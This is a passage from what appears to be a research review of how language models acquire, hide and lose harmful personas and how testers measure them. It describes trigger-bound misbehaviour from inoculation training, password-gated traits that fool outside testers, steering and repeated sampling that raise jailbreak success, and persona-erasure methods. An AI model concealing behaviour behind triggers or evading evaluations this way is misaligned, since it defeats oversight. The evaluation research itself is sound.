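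In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained models on insecure code under an inoculation prompt. The models rarely misbehaved by default, but a system prompt such as "You are evil" easily brought the misbehaviour back. A seemingly unrelated line about writing code also did so to some degree.

Dubiński and colleagues found that even innocent prompts can bring out misaligned behaviour. They trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the "malicious, evil" instruction, then tested it with system prompts such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI". The inoculated models gave misaligned answers up to 31% of the time, depending on the prompt. The same prompts had no such effect on the original model or on a version trained on secure code, so the misbehaviour came from the training and not from the prompts' meaning.

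The researchers also planted a Hitler persona in GPT-4.1 by training it on 90 answers that matched his biography, such as a fondness for Wagner, mixed with 3,000 ordinary examples. All 90 questions asked for the same unusual answer format. In that format, models trained without inoculation called themselves Hitler 31% of the time. Ten other models were inoculated with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" during training. When tested without it, seven of them called themselves Hitler in at most 1% of answers. One of the ten still had the persona, and the researchers left it out of the later tests. When they restored the instruction in the other nine, the rate rose to nearly 100%. The instruction "Never adopt any unexpected characters" also led models to call themselves Hitler at a substantial rate. With "When roleplaying, be funny!", the rate ranged from 0% in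 some models to 90% in others.

Some of this sensitivity was present without inoculation, since the instruction to be funny also raised the rate in the uninoculated models, from 31% to 69%. But inoculation training reversed the effect of the inoculation instruction, which lowered the rate to zero in the uninoculated models and reliably produced the character in the inoculated ones.

Harmful behaviour returned much less than the name did. The inoculated models gave misaligned answers to 6% of the open questions without a system prompt and 13% with the training instruction. As with Voldemort in Personascope, a measure of who is speaking would exaggerate how much of the harmful behaviour had returned.

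The result also depended on the wording of one sentence. When Dubiński and colleagues trained models with an instruction about answering as a well-known 20th-century person might, none of them called themselves Hitler by default. They did so only when given that instruction or a close paraphrase. Both sets of models had seen the same 90 answers, but a tester trying random prompts would have judged these models much safer than the first set.

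Commercial training may leave fewer accidental triggers than these experiments did. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on wrong answers to trivia under an inoculation prompt. When given the same prompt again, the model misbehaved on 21.6% of the open questions if another model had written the training answers, but on 11.6% if it had written them itself. Similar and opposite prompts had no effect when the model had written its own answers. Including written reasoning in the training data also reduced misbehavior, from 18.4% to 3.1% in DeepSeek-V3.1. Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own answers and often its own reasoning. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that inoculation during reinforcement learning reduced misalignment by 75% to 90%, and Anthropic has begun to use the method in training Claude.

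### Narrowing the triggers

One way to reduce accidental triggers is to show the model good behaviour under many different prompts. In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) did this with a set of clean examples that made up 5% of the data, repeated until they filled a quarter of the training. They paired these examples with varied ordinary prompts, including negations of the inoculation prompt, and used the inoculation prompt for the rest of the data. Across six combinations of model and trait, models trained this way showed the unwanted trait without being asked to less often than models trained with ordinary inoculation, but they still showed it when asked.

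When they then replaced up to half of the bad answers under the inoculation prompt with clean ones, the trait's strength under that prompt fell roughly in proportion. So a prompt test can track how much bad data a model was trained on, at least when the tester has the exact prompt from training. The experiments with insecure code used a cue that only resembled the training data, which might be why the amount of bad data made so little difference there.

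Dymkiewicz and colleagues also showed how to defeat such a test. They trained models to express the trait when the inoculation prompt came with a particular password, and to behave well when the password was wrong or missing. Even the most effective wrong password brought out much less of the trait than the right one. They suggest this as a safeguard, since a company could delete the password from users' messages. But an outside tester could request the trait in plain words, see little of it, and conclude that training had mostly removed it.

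Developers can also avoid tying the trait to a prompt. In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained a small set of extra weights, called an adapter, to produce the unwanted trait. They kept this adapter frozen and attached while a second adapter learned from the mixed data, then discarded the first. In three cases where inoculation prompting had left accidental triggers, they found none after using the basic version of this method, but the models also learned less of what the researchers wanted to teach.

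To look for triggers they had not thought of, Riché and colleagues had an automated auditor hold 20 conversations with each model. They took the 50 user messages that drew the most harm from each model and tried the combined set on every model. The models trained with the basic adapter misbehaved no more than the model did before any fine-tuning. The researchers call this weak evidence that the triggers are gone, because the auditor may have missed some. The comparison is still a good pattern for a persona test, because it pools the most effective prompts found against any model and counts only misbehaviour beyond the original model's.

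Misbehavior tied to a trigger can appear without it, even when the trigger has no meaning outside the training. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) invented a token and trained a base model of 120 billion parameters on documents about AIs that misbehave only when the token is present. They then taught the model to give risky advice with the token in its system prompt. Without the token, it gave such advice at a rate of 0.21, compared with 0.49 for a model given the same prompts but not trained on the documents. But prompts similar in meaning to the training prompt made the model misbehave more often, even without the token. The method also did not work reliably in models of 30 and 550 billion parameters, so the leakage may depend on details of the training.

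### Erasing a persona from the weights

Li and colleagues approached the problem from the other side and tried to remove personas that models already had. They call a persona $p$ $\varepsilon$-inaccessible in a model with weights $\theta$ if

$$E_p(\theta; c, x) \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } c \in \mathcal{C}(p) \text{ and } x \in \mathcal{X}(p).$$

Here $c$ is a system prompt that describes the persona and asks for it, and $x$ is a question whose answer could reveal the persona. $E_p$ is the average strength of the persona in the model's answers, from 0 to 1. The definition covers whether any request can bring out the persona, but it ignores prompt length and so doesn't capture how much context is needed, which is what the proposed measure is for.

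Their benchmark covers five personas (sycophantic, hallucinating, impolite, apathetic and evil) in six models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with between 8 and 70 billion parameters. Each persona has a desirable counterpart, such as a respectful character for the impolite one. The researchers test every edited model on 50 new questions under five newly worded instructions, which makes 250 requests for the persona and 250 for its counterpart. They report four scores from 0 to 100:

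- Target forgetting is 100 when the judge finds no trace of the persona in any answer, and 0 when the persona dominates every answer.
- Counterpart preservation measures how well the model still plays the desirable character.
- Response quality measures whether the answers are coherent, relevant and complete.
- General utility averages four standard tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and instruction following.

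The last three scores are included because a model can appear to forget a persona for the wrong reasons. Li and colleagues tested several existing methods for making models forget specific texts, including negative preference optimisation, which trains a model to give unwanted answers a lower probability. When they used it on the impolite persona in Llama 3.1 8B, a measure of how much of the reference answers the model could reproduce fell from 0.219 to 0.042, but target forgetting rose only from 5.3 to 8.5. The model had become worse at predicting the old insults but was still rude in other words.

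Training with two other methods wrecked the models' ability to write. The judge could make sense of only 19 of the 250 answers from one model and 3 from the other, and both scored about 1 out of 100 for quality. Yet their forgetting scores, 73.7 and 75.0, looked far better than those of the earlier methods. Such models would also look very safe if measured by attack success rate, because gibberish contains no usable harm, so a persona test needs to report how many answers the judge could grade.

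These figures come from a short trial of 30 training updates. With more training and better settings, negative preference optimisation reached 49.0 for the impolite persona and 99.5 for the sycophantic one in the same model, so its weakness is inconsistent results more than outright failure.

### Pushing down one direction and anchoring the rest

Li and colleagues designed a method, PACE, to suppress a persona without this damage. They computed a persona vector for each layer by comparing the original model's answers to the same questions when it answered as the persona and when it answered as its counterpart. Because the questions matched, the difference should mostly reflect the persona rather than the topic. They chose a layer where the vector clearly separated the two kinds of request and where pushing activations against it weakened the persona.

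PACE then changes the weights so that a request for the persona produces different activations just before the model begins to answer. Let $h_t$ be the activation after such a request and $h_c$ the original model's activation after a request for the counterpart. Let $s_t$ and $s_c$ be their positions along the persona direction, and $h_t^{\perp}$ and $h_c^{\perp}$ what is left when that direction is taken out. For each pair of requests, the training minimises

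$$\max(s_t - s_c + m,\ 0) + \lambda\left[1 - \cos\left(h_t^{\perp}, h_c^{\perp}\right)\right].$$

The first term pushes the activation down along the persona direction until it lies below the counterpart's by a margin $m$. The second keeps the rest of the activation pointing the same way as the counterpart's, so that the model can give a sensible answer instead. The constant $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second term. In a test on one Gemma model, the two terms together gave a forgetting score of 59.2, compared with 18.3 for the first term alone and 14.9 for the second alone.

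The table gives target forgetting before and after PACE in the three smaller models:

| Persona | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3.5 9B | Gemma 4 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic | 3.6 → 100 | 0.5 → 79.6 | 0.2 → 77.9 |
| Hallucinating | 13.1 → 93.6 | 5.2 → 94.2 | 7.9 → 75.5 |
| Impolite | 3.7 → 100 | 0 → 100 | 0 → 100 |
| Apathetic | 41.2 → 100 | 21.5 → 100 | 33.4 → 100 |
| Evil | 64.1 → 100 | 83.4 → 97.6 | 26.9 → 97.8 |

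The answers usually stayed coherent and often improved, though general utility fell by several points in many cases. The larger models gave similar results, except that sycophancy in Gemma 4 31B reached only 52.8.

Before editing, all three models were rude on request almost every time, but they resisted the evil persona to very different degrees. The larger Qwen3.8 27B scored 93.7 for resisting the evil persona without any editing, and it declined the role in the example that Li and colleagues print. Editing with PACE raised its score to 99.1. A prompt test therefore barely distinguishes a model that refuses to be evil from one edited to be unable to, even though the two may differ greatly in how easily ablation or fine-tuning would bring the persona back.

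PACE may also have made the models less likely to follow persona instructions of any kind. Because the desirable counterparts closely resemble the ordinary Assistant, a model that ignored its system prompt and always answered as the Assistant would do well on forgetting, counterpart preservation and quality. The Llama model edited against impoliteness provides some evidence of this, since its score for instruction following dropped by 10.5 points. Testing a harmless but distinctive character, like the Curie control in Personascope, would show whether this happened, but none of the four scores covers such a character.

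### How much the forgetting scores establish

The definition covers every prompt that requests the persona, but the benchmark uses five instructions. Li and colleagues used 50 questions to attack the edited Llama, and the attacking model adjusted its wording after seeing each reply. The attack lowered the forgetting score from 99.5 to 75.5 for sycophancy and from 90.5 to 70.5 for hallucination, while the scores for the impolite, apathetic and evil personas stayed at 91.5 or above.

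A score of 75.5 could mean that the worst answer to nearly every question was faintly flattering, or that the model relapsed completely on about 12 of the 50 questions. The average doesn't distinguish these cases, though the second would be much worse for a developer. It is also unclear how much of the drop came from the attacker's skill, because the worst of five answers will usually look worse than a single answer even if nobody adapts the prompts. Milder changes had little effect on the scores. The sycophancy score never fell below 94.5 over five turns of scripted conversation, and the impolite persona's score stayed at 100 when the prompts were translated into four other languages.

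The averages also hide how far a result falls short of the definition, which allows no exceptions. Llama's average of 93.6 for hallucination over 250 requests could include up to 16 answers in which the persona dominates completely. The researchers also took only the model's most likely answer to each request, whereas the definition concerns the average over all the answers it might give. They could easily have missed a persona that appeared in one sample out of ten, much as Llama 2's harmful answers went unnoticed until Nguyen and colleagues sampled repeatedly.

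Even a perfect result would leave out contexts that don't request the persona, which include nearly all the accidental triggers that Dubiński and colleagues found. One trigger was a fishing trip, and another was the instruction "Never adopt any unexpected characters", which produced the opposite of what it requested. A model could meet the definition exactly for the evil persona and still adopt that persona when someone mentions fish. Expanding $\mathcal{C}(p)$ to every possible prompt would include these contexts, but by Wolf and colleagues' argument, practically no model would then pass for a small $\varepsilon$.

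Li and colleagues did not test whether further training brings an erased persona back, leaving that to future work, and each of their results comes from a single training run. One reason to expect the personas to return quickly is that both terms of PACE's objective depend only on activations up to the chosen layer, so later layers receive no training signal. In the Llama model edited against sycophancy, those later layers are the second half of the network. Whatever they contribute to writing flattery is probably still there, and the edit may have changed only whether a request triggers it. Adding the persona direction back at the chosen layer would test this with little compute.

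## Whether the measures agree, and what a usable score would need

Steering a model with a persona direction can also bring out the persona, but the results may not match those of a prompt that asks for the same persona. The few studies that run several such tests on the same models find large disagreements, so the test that is easiest to run may not rank models in the same order as the others.

### A conscientious persona that helps with crimes

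Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Non Grata*, gave four open models the same 24 personalities by system prompt and by activation steering. They built the personalities from the Big Five, the traits psychologists most often use to describe people: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Each model received about 380 harmful requests, and a classifier marked its answers as safe or unsafe.

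To steer towards a trait, the researchers took 200 pairs of sentences that expressed a high and a low level of it. They averaged the difference in the model's activations over the pairs and scaled the result to length one, which gave a direction $\hat v_t$ for trait $t$. While the model answered a request, they changed its activation $h$ at eight layers to

$$\tilde h = h + \alpha\sum_t d_t\,\hat v_t.$$

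Here $d_t$ is $+1$ for a high level of the trait and $-1$ for a low level, and $\alpha$ is the strength, which was 1 in the main experiment. The prompt contains no description of the persona.

On Llama 3.1 8B, the two methods gave very different attack success rates:

| Persona | System prompt | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Conscientious and agreeable | 3.7% | 81.8% |
| Low conscientiousness | 41.4% | 29.5% |
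| High neuroticism | 31.3% | 8.7% |
| High extraversion | 5.6% | 48.0% |
| Low extraversion | 20.9% | 62.5% |
| Machiavellian, narcissistic and psychopathic | 31.3% | 66.2% |

The rate was 3.3% with a neutral system prompt, so prompting for the conscientious, agreeable persona did almost no harm. But steering towards that persona had the highest success rate of all 24, and its harmful answers were coherent and well organised.

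Li, Yang and colleagues explain this by the angle between the trait directions and the refusal direction. In Llama, the conscientiousness direction points slightly away from refusal, with a cosine similarity between −0.13 and −0.22 depending on the layer. Only neuroticism points slightly towards it. Steering towards conscientiousness therefore pushes the model away from refusing, regardless of what the word means, while a prompt that describes a careful person leaves refusals in place.

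This explains why steering towards high conscientiousness did more harm than steering towards low, and why high neuroticism did the least, though the researchers call their account partial. If only the angle to the refusal direction mattered, reversing a direction should reverse its effect. Steering towards low conscientiousness should have made Llama refuse more than usual, but the success rate rose to 29.5%. Steering towards either high or low extraversion raised it too. Pushing the activations in almost any direction may weaken refusals, and steering in random directions of the same length would show how much of the effect comes from this.

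Steering and prompting rank personas differently by harm, and not only because steering imposes a persona more strongly. To compare their strength, the researchers had another model rate how strongly answers to everyday questions showed each persona. Of the five steering strengths they tried, the one in the main experiment matched the prompts best. At a quarter of that strength, steering did less harm overall than prompting, but the order of five test personas was still nearly the reverse of their order under prompting. Across all 24 personas, however, the rank correlation between the two methods was only −0.37, which is borderline evidence for a general inversion, so the conscientious persona is more a striking exception than a typical case.

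The methods also disagreed about which model was safest:

| Model | Neutral prompt | Average over persona prompts | Average over steered personas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.3% | 17.3% | 61.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 10.7% | 31.6% | 10.8% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 2.8% | 25.2% | 9.4% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 4.3% | 28.9% | 3.5% |

Llama looks the most deeply trained of the four models when tested with persona prompts, but by far the most shallowly trained when tested with steering. The prompts ranked similarly by danger across the models, with rank correlations between 0.71 and 0.96, so a tester who used only prompts would have found consistent results and had no reason to doubt them.

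Gemma's rate under steering stayed between 9.5% and 11.7% for every persona, close to its rate with a neutral prompt. Li, Yang and colleagues suggest that its safety mechanisms resist this kind of disturbance. Or the steering may have been too weak to affect Gemma, since they matched the strength of steering to that of prompting only in Llama. The inversion reappeared in a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, where the conscientious persona reached 60.0%, but not in QwQ, another reasoning model of the same size.

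Like most measurements of fine-tuning, these rates count unsafe answers, so they can't distinguish a harmful character from an obliging assistant that no longer refuses. Steering may have disabled refusals without bringing out a harmful character, while the prompts for reckless or manipulative personas probably did change the character. If so, the two rates differ partly because they measure different things.

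### Predicting what unseen prompts will find

A tester can try only some prompts, so a test of the model's internals would help if it predicted the success of untried prompts. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) looked for such predictors in their paper *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. They used eight methods to make 64 versions of Llama 3 8B forget hazardous biology, and added one published version. They then tried to recover the knowledge with five prompt attacks and six kinds of tampering, including fine-tuning, deleting weights and disturbing the activations.

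The stronger of two types of fine-tuning recovered at least as much as the best prompt attack in 64 of 65 models. Fine-tuning also matched or beat, in 60 models, a prompt attack that the UK AI Security Institute ran and kept secret from its co-authors. Fine-tuning therefore gives a cautious estimate of what an unknown prompt could do.

But the estimate can be far too cautious. One model, edited to forget certain knowledge, scored 26% on a multiple-choice test of it, about as well as guessing. The best prompt attack raised this to 28% and the best tampering attack to 66%, close to the original model's 70%. A tester who used only tampering would have expected prompts to recover nearly all of the knowledge, even though testing with prompts alone would have suggested it was gone.

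Che and colleagues also fitted regressions to predict the success of the best prompt attack from a few other attacks. With four predictors, the correlation between predicted and actual success was 0.77 when all four were prompt attacks and 0.83 when some were tampering attacks. Including tampering attacks thus raised the share of variation explained from about 59% to 69%, a useful but modest gain. It did not consistently improve predictions of the average success of prompt attacks. Prompt attacks correlated with one another at 0.78 to 0.97, so any one of them already predicted the others well.

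For safety training, the evidence is weaker. The researchers repeated the comparison on nine published versions of Llama 3 8B, eight of which had extra training to refuse harmful requests. Fine-tuning beat the best prompt attack on all but one model, but how well one type of attack worked did not clearly predict how well the other did. Nine models are too few to rule out a moderate correlation. All the models in the study descend from a single one, and the tests concern facts and refusals, so it is unknown whether how well tampering works would predict how easily a prompt brings out a cruel character.

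Models that respond similarly to prompts can also differ under further training. *DANGERLENS* (2026) compares Qwen1.5 models that had learned to comply with harmful requests before safety training against models that had not. After safety training, both groups refused about equally often. When both were then trained on harmful examples, the attack success rate at first rose faster in the models that had previously learned to comply. This held across three model sizes, with three training runs each.

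The models compared had the same final safety training and the same later harmful training, so the comparison is good evidence that the earlier behaviour left something in the weights that refusal rates did not reveal. A prompt test and a relearning test can therefore both be accurate and still give different results for how deep the safety training is.

### Other reasons for a high or low score

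A model's acting ability might affect its score as much as its safety training does. *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models* (Fitz, Romero and colleagues, 2025) reports how five models did on standard tests after being told to take on extreme personalities, such as a very careless and lazy one. GPT-4.1's general knowledge and safety scores both changed, while in some other models only the safety scores did. The paper suggests that "smarter models are better actors". If so, making a model more capable could make harmful personas easier to bring out, even with the same safety training.

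*Too Good to be Bad* (Yi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested acting directly by having leading chat models play 800 fictional characters, 200 at each of four moral levels. A judge model scored each portrayal, starting from 5 points and deducting for anything out of character. The average was 3.21 for heroes such as Jean Valjean, 3.14 for flawed but good characters, 2.71 for egoists and 2.62 for villains such as King Joffrey. A model's general chat ranking was a poor predictor of how well it played villains. GLM-4.6 ranked tenth for chat and first for villains, while Claude Opus 4.1 with reasoning ranked first for chat and fourteenth for villains.

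Yi and colleagues blame safety training for the models' poor portrayals of villains. That is plausible, but they compared only finished chat models, and without the base models we can't tell whether villains are simply harder to write. Some of their figures also fit the explanation badly. Among the villains, for instance, characters described as loyal lost more points than those described as cruel, although no developer trains a model against loyalty.

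Their heroes are still a valuable control. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than any other model on the flawed but good characters but came tenth on villains, so its weak villains can't be due to a general inability to act. But a model that plays a villain badly isn't necessarily behaving safely. In one scene between two scheming rulers, Claude Opus 4.1 replaced the scheming with insults and physical threats, which would lower its score for acting but might raise its score on a measure of harmful language.

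Refusing everything can also look like deep training. In *Who's asking?* (Ghandeharioun, Yuan and colleagues, 2024), Llama 2 13B chat answered about 10% of disguised harmful requests, instead of 30%, when statements in the prompt described the user as unlawful. But it also answered only about three of the set's ten or so harmless questions, all of which it had answered without those statements. Steering the model's activations changed its answers to harmful requests and mostly didn't affect its answers to harmless ones. On a persona test with only harmful questions, the general refusal would have looked like a gain in safety.

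The closest evidence that a villain's tone could mislead a judge comes from safety filters. *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (2025) found that filters flag harmless historical and medical text because it contains terms such as "bomb" or "Nazi party". A judge might likewise mark a harmless response as harmful because a pirate character threatens to blow up a ship.

Judges may instead miss harm that is less obvious. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports that language models are generally worse at spotting unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance, where they do poorly, than at spotting explicit violence. A persona test that relies on them could therefore overrate the harm from an obvious villain and underrate the harm from a dishonest accountant who sounds plausible. Judge errors can also vary with the model being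 tested. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a real case in which two judges often marked a safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 as harmful but rarely made this mistake with other models.

Finally, developers can train against the prompts in a published test. This can be legitimate and may even help more broadly. *Disentangling Intent from Role* (2026) trains models against persona prompts that an automated search keeps improving, and its method also made models refuse more harmful requests that had no persona. On the hardest set, the method cut the attack success rate of Qwen2.5 7B to 24.2%, lower than any method it was compared with. But the personas the search found were quite similar, with an average similarity of 0.83. Good results on more prompts of this kind would be weak evidence about whether a harmful persona would come out during a conversation about grief, for example.

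### What a score would have to fix

Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that testers state what counts as success, which harmful goals they sample and what resources the attacker has. A persona score needs more than this. The specification here is a synthesis of the evidence, and no source proposes it as a whole:

- The set of contexts. Testers should report results separately for prompts that name a character, describe one, show examples of its answers, or lead up to it in ordinary conversation. They should also keep some contexts secret from developers.
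- Average or worst case. An average over contexts suits questions about ordinary users, while the most effective context matters more for deliberate misuse.
- The budget, meaning the number of tokens in the context and the number of attempts per question. Sampling settings belong here too.
- The judge. It should score the character's identity, the harm in its advice and the coherence of the text separately, and testers should measure its errors for each model. *Personascope* showed how much leading questions can inflate a score, so the questions should be open.
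- A comparison with the base model in as similar a format as possible, to show what post-training changed.
- A harmless persona that is about as unusual as the harmful one, to show how willing and able the model is to play any character.

Most of these requirements can already be met. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), for example, compares prompting, steering and fine-tuning on 50 behaviours and scores trait, coherence and relevance separately. The base model is the hardest to get, because developers of commercial models seldom release it. They would have to run that part of the test themselves.

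The first three requirements can be written as a pair of formulas. Let $p(c,x)$ be the probability that one answer to question $x$ shows the persona after context $c$. For contexts of up to $n$ tokens and $k$ independent attempts, the average-case and worst-case scores are

$$S_{\text{avg}}(n,k)=\mathbb{E}_{c,x}\!\left[1-(1-p(c,x))^k\right],\qquad S_{\text{worst}}(n,k)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\!\left[1-\big(1-\max_{c}p(c,x)\big)^k\right].$$

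The number of attempts can matter more than the attack. Chouldechova and colleagues gave Llama 2 7B chat the set of 160 requests that includes the one about dating apps, without using any attack. They sampled 50 answers to each request at a high temperature, which makes answers more random. At least one answer succeeded for 83% of the requests. The best of 17 elaborate attacks in an earlier study had reached 88%, with a similar number of attempts but a different judge.

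Two models with the same score on one attempt can also score differently when each question is tried many times. Suppose one model shows the persona 1% of the time on every question, while another always shows it on 1% of the questions and never on the rest. Both score 1% on a single attempt. After 100 attempts per question, the first model will have shown the persona at least once on about 63% of the questions, and the second still on only 1%.

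Real models show the same effect in a less extreme form. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, analysed repeated attacks on several models with 159 harmful requests. For any one request, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts. The average success rate across requests rises much more slowly, following a power law, when enough requests have a tiny chance of success. Llama 3 8B's average rose faster than a power law because it had no such resistant requests, and every one succeeded within the budget. Testers should publish the success rate for each request, because the average doesn't show whether a model is slightly unreliable on every request or completely unreliable on a few.

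The base model and the harmless persona are most useful as comparisons when used together. Suppose a prompt brings out a harmful persona and a harmless one 20% of the time each in a base model. After post-training, the rates fall to 2% for the harmful persona and 10% for the harmless one. The odds have then fallen by a factor of 12.25 for the harmful persona and 2.25 for the harmless one. Dividing the first factor by the second leaves a reduction of about 5.4 times that is specific to the harmful persona. The remaining factor of 2.25 reflects the model becoming less likely to play characters in general.

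### Two models whose curves cross

Even with all these choices fixed, one number can rank models misleadingly. Take two invented models that a tester prompts with examples of a harmful persona. Without examples, model A shows the persona in 0.1% of its answers, and each example doubles the odds. Model B starts at 1%, but each example multiplies its odds by only 1.2. After $n$ examples, the odds are

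$$\text{A: }\ \frac{1}{999}\cdot 2^n \qquad\qquad \text{B: }\ \frac{1}{99}\cdot 1.2^n.$$

| Examples | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| 4 | 1.6% | 2.1% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 2.5% |
| 10 | 51% | 6% |
| 25 | over 99.9% | 49% |

With no examples, A seems ten times safer than B. After ten, B seems much safer, and the curves cross between four and five. Counting the examples needed to bring out the persona doesn't give a consistent ranking either, because the count depends on the chosen rate. B needs fewer examples than A to reach 2% (four versus five) but more to reach 50% (26 versus ten).

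The number of attempts also affects the comparison. If a tester gives no examples but samples 100 answers, the chance of seeing the persona at least once is about 63% for B and 10% for A. A will therefore look safer in a test that allows many attempts on short prompts, and B will look safer in one that allows a single attempt on a long prompt.

A curve shows the starting rate separately from the effect of each example, much as Anil and colleagues separated the intercept from the exponent. A second curve, for a harmless character, would show whether A learns faster from its prompt in general. Real curves may flatten as later examples have less effect, so testers should measure them at several prompt lengths instead of extrapolating from two points.

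Which model is better also depends on the product. A company that accepts only one short message per user has reason to prefer A. If users can paste in long documents, B is safer at ten examples, but by 25 it too shows the persona about half the time.
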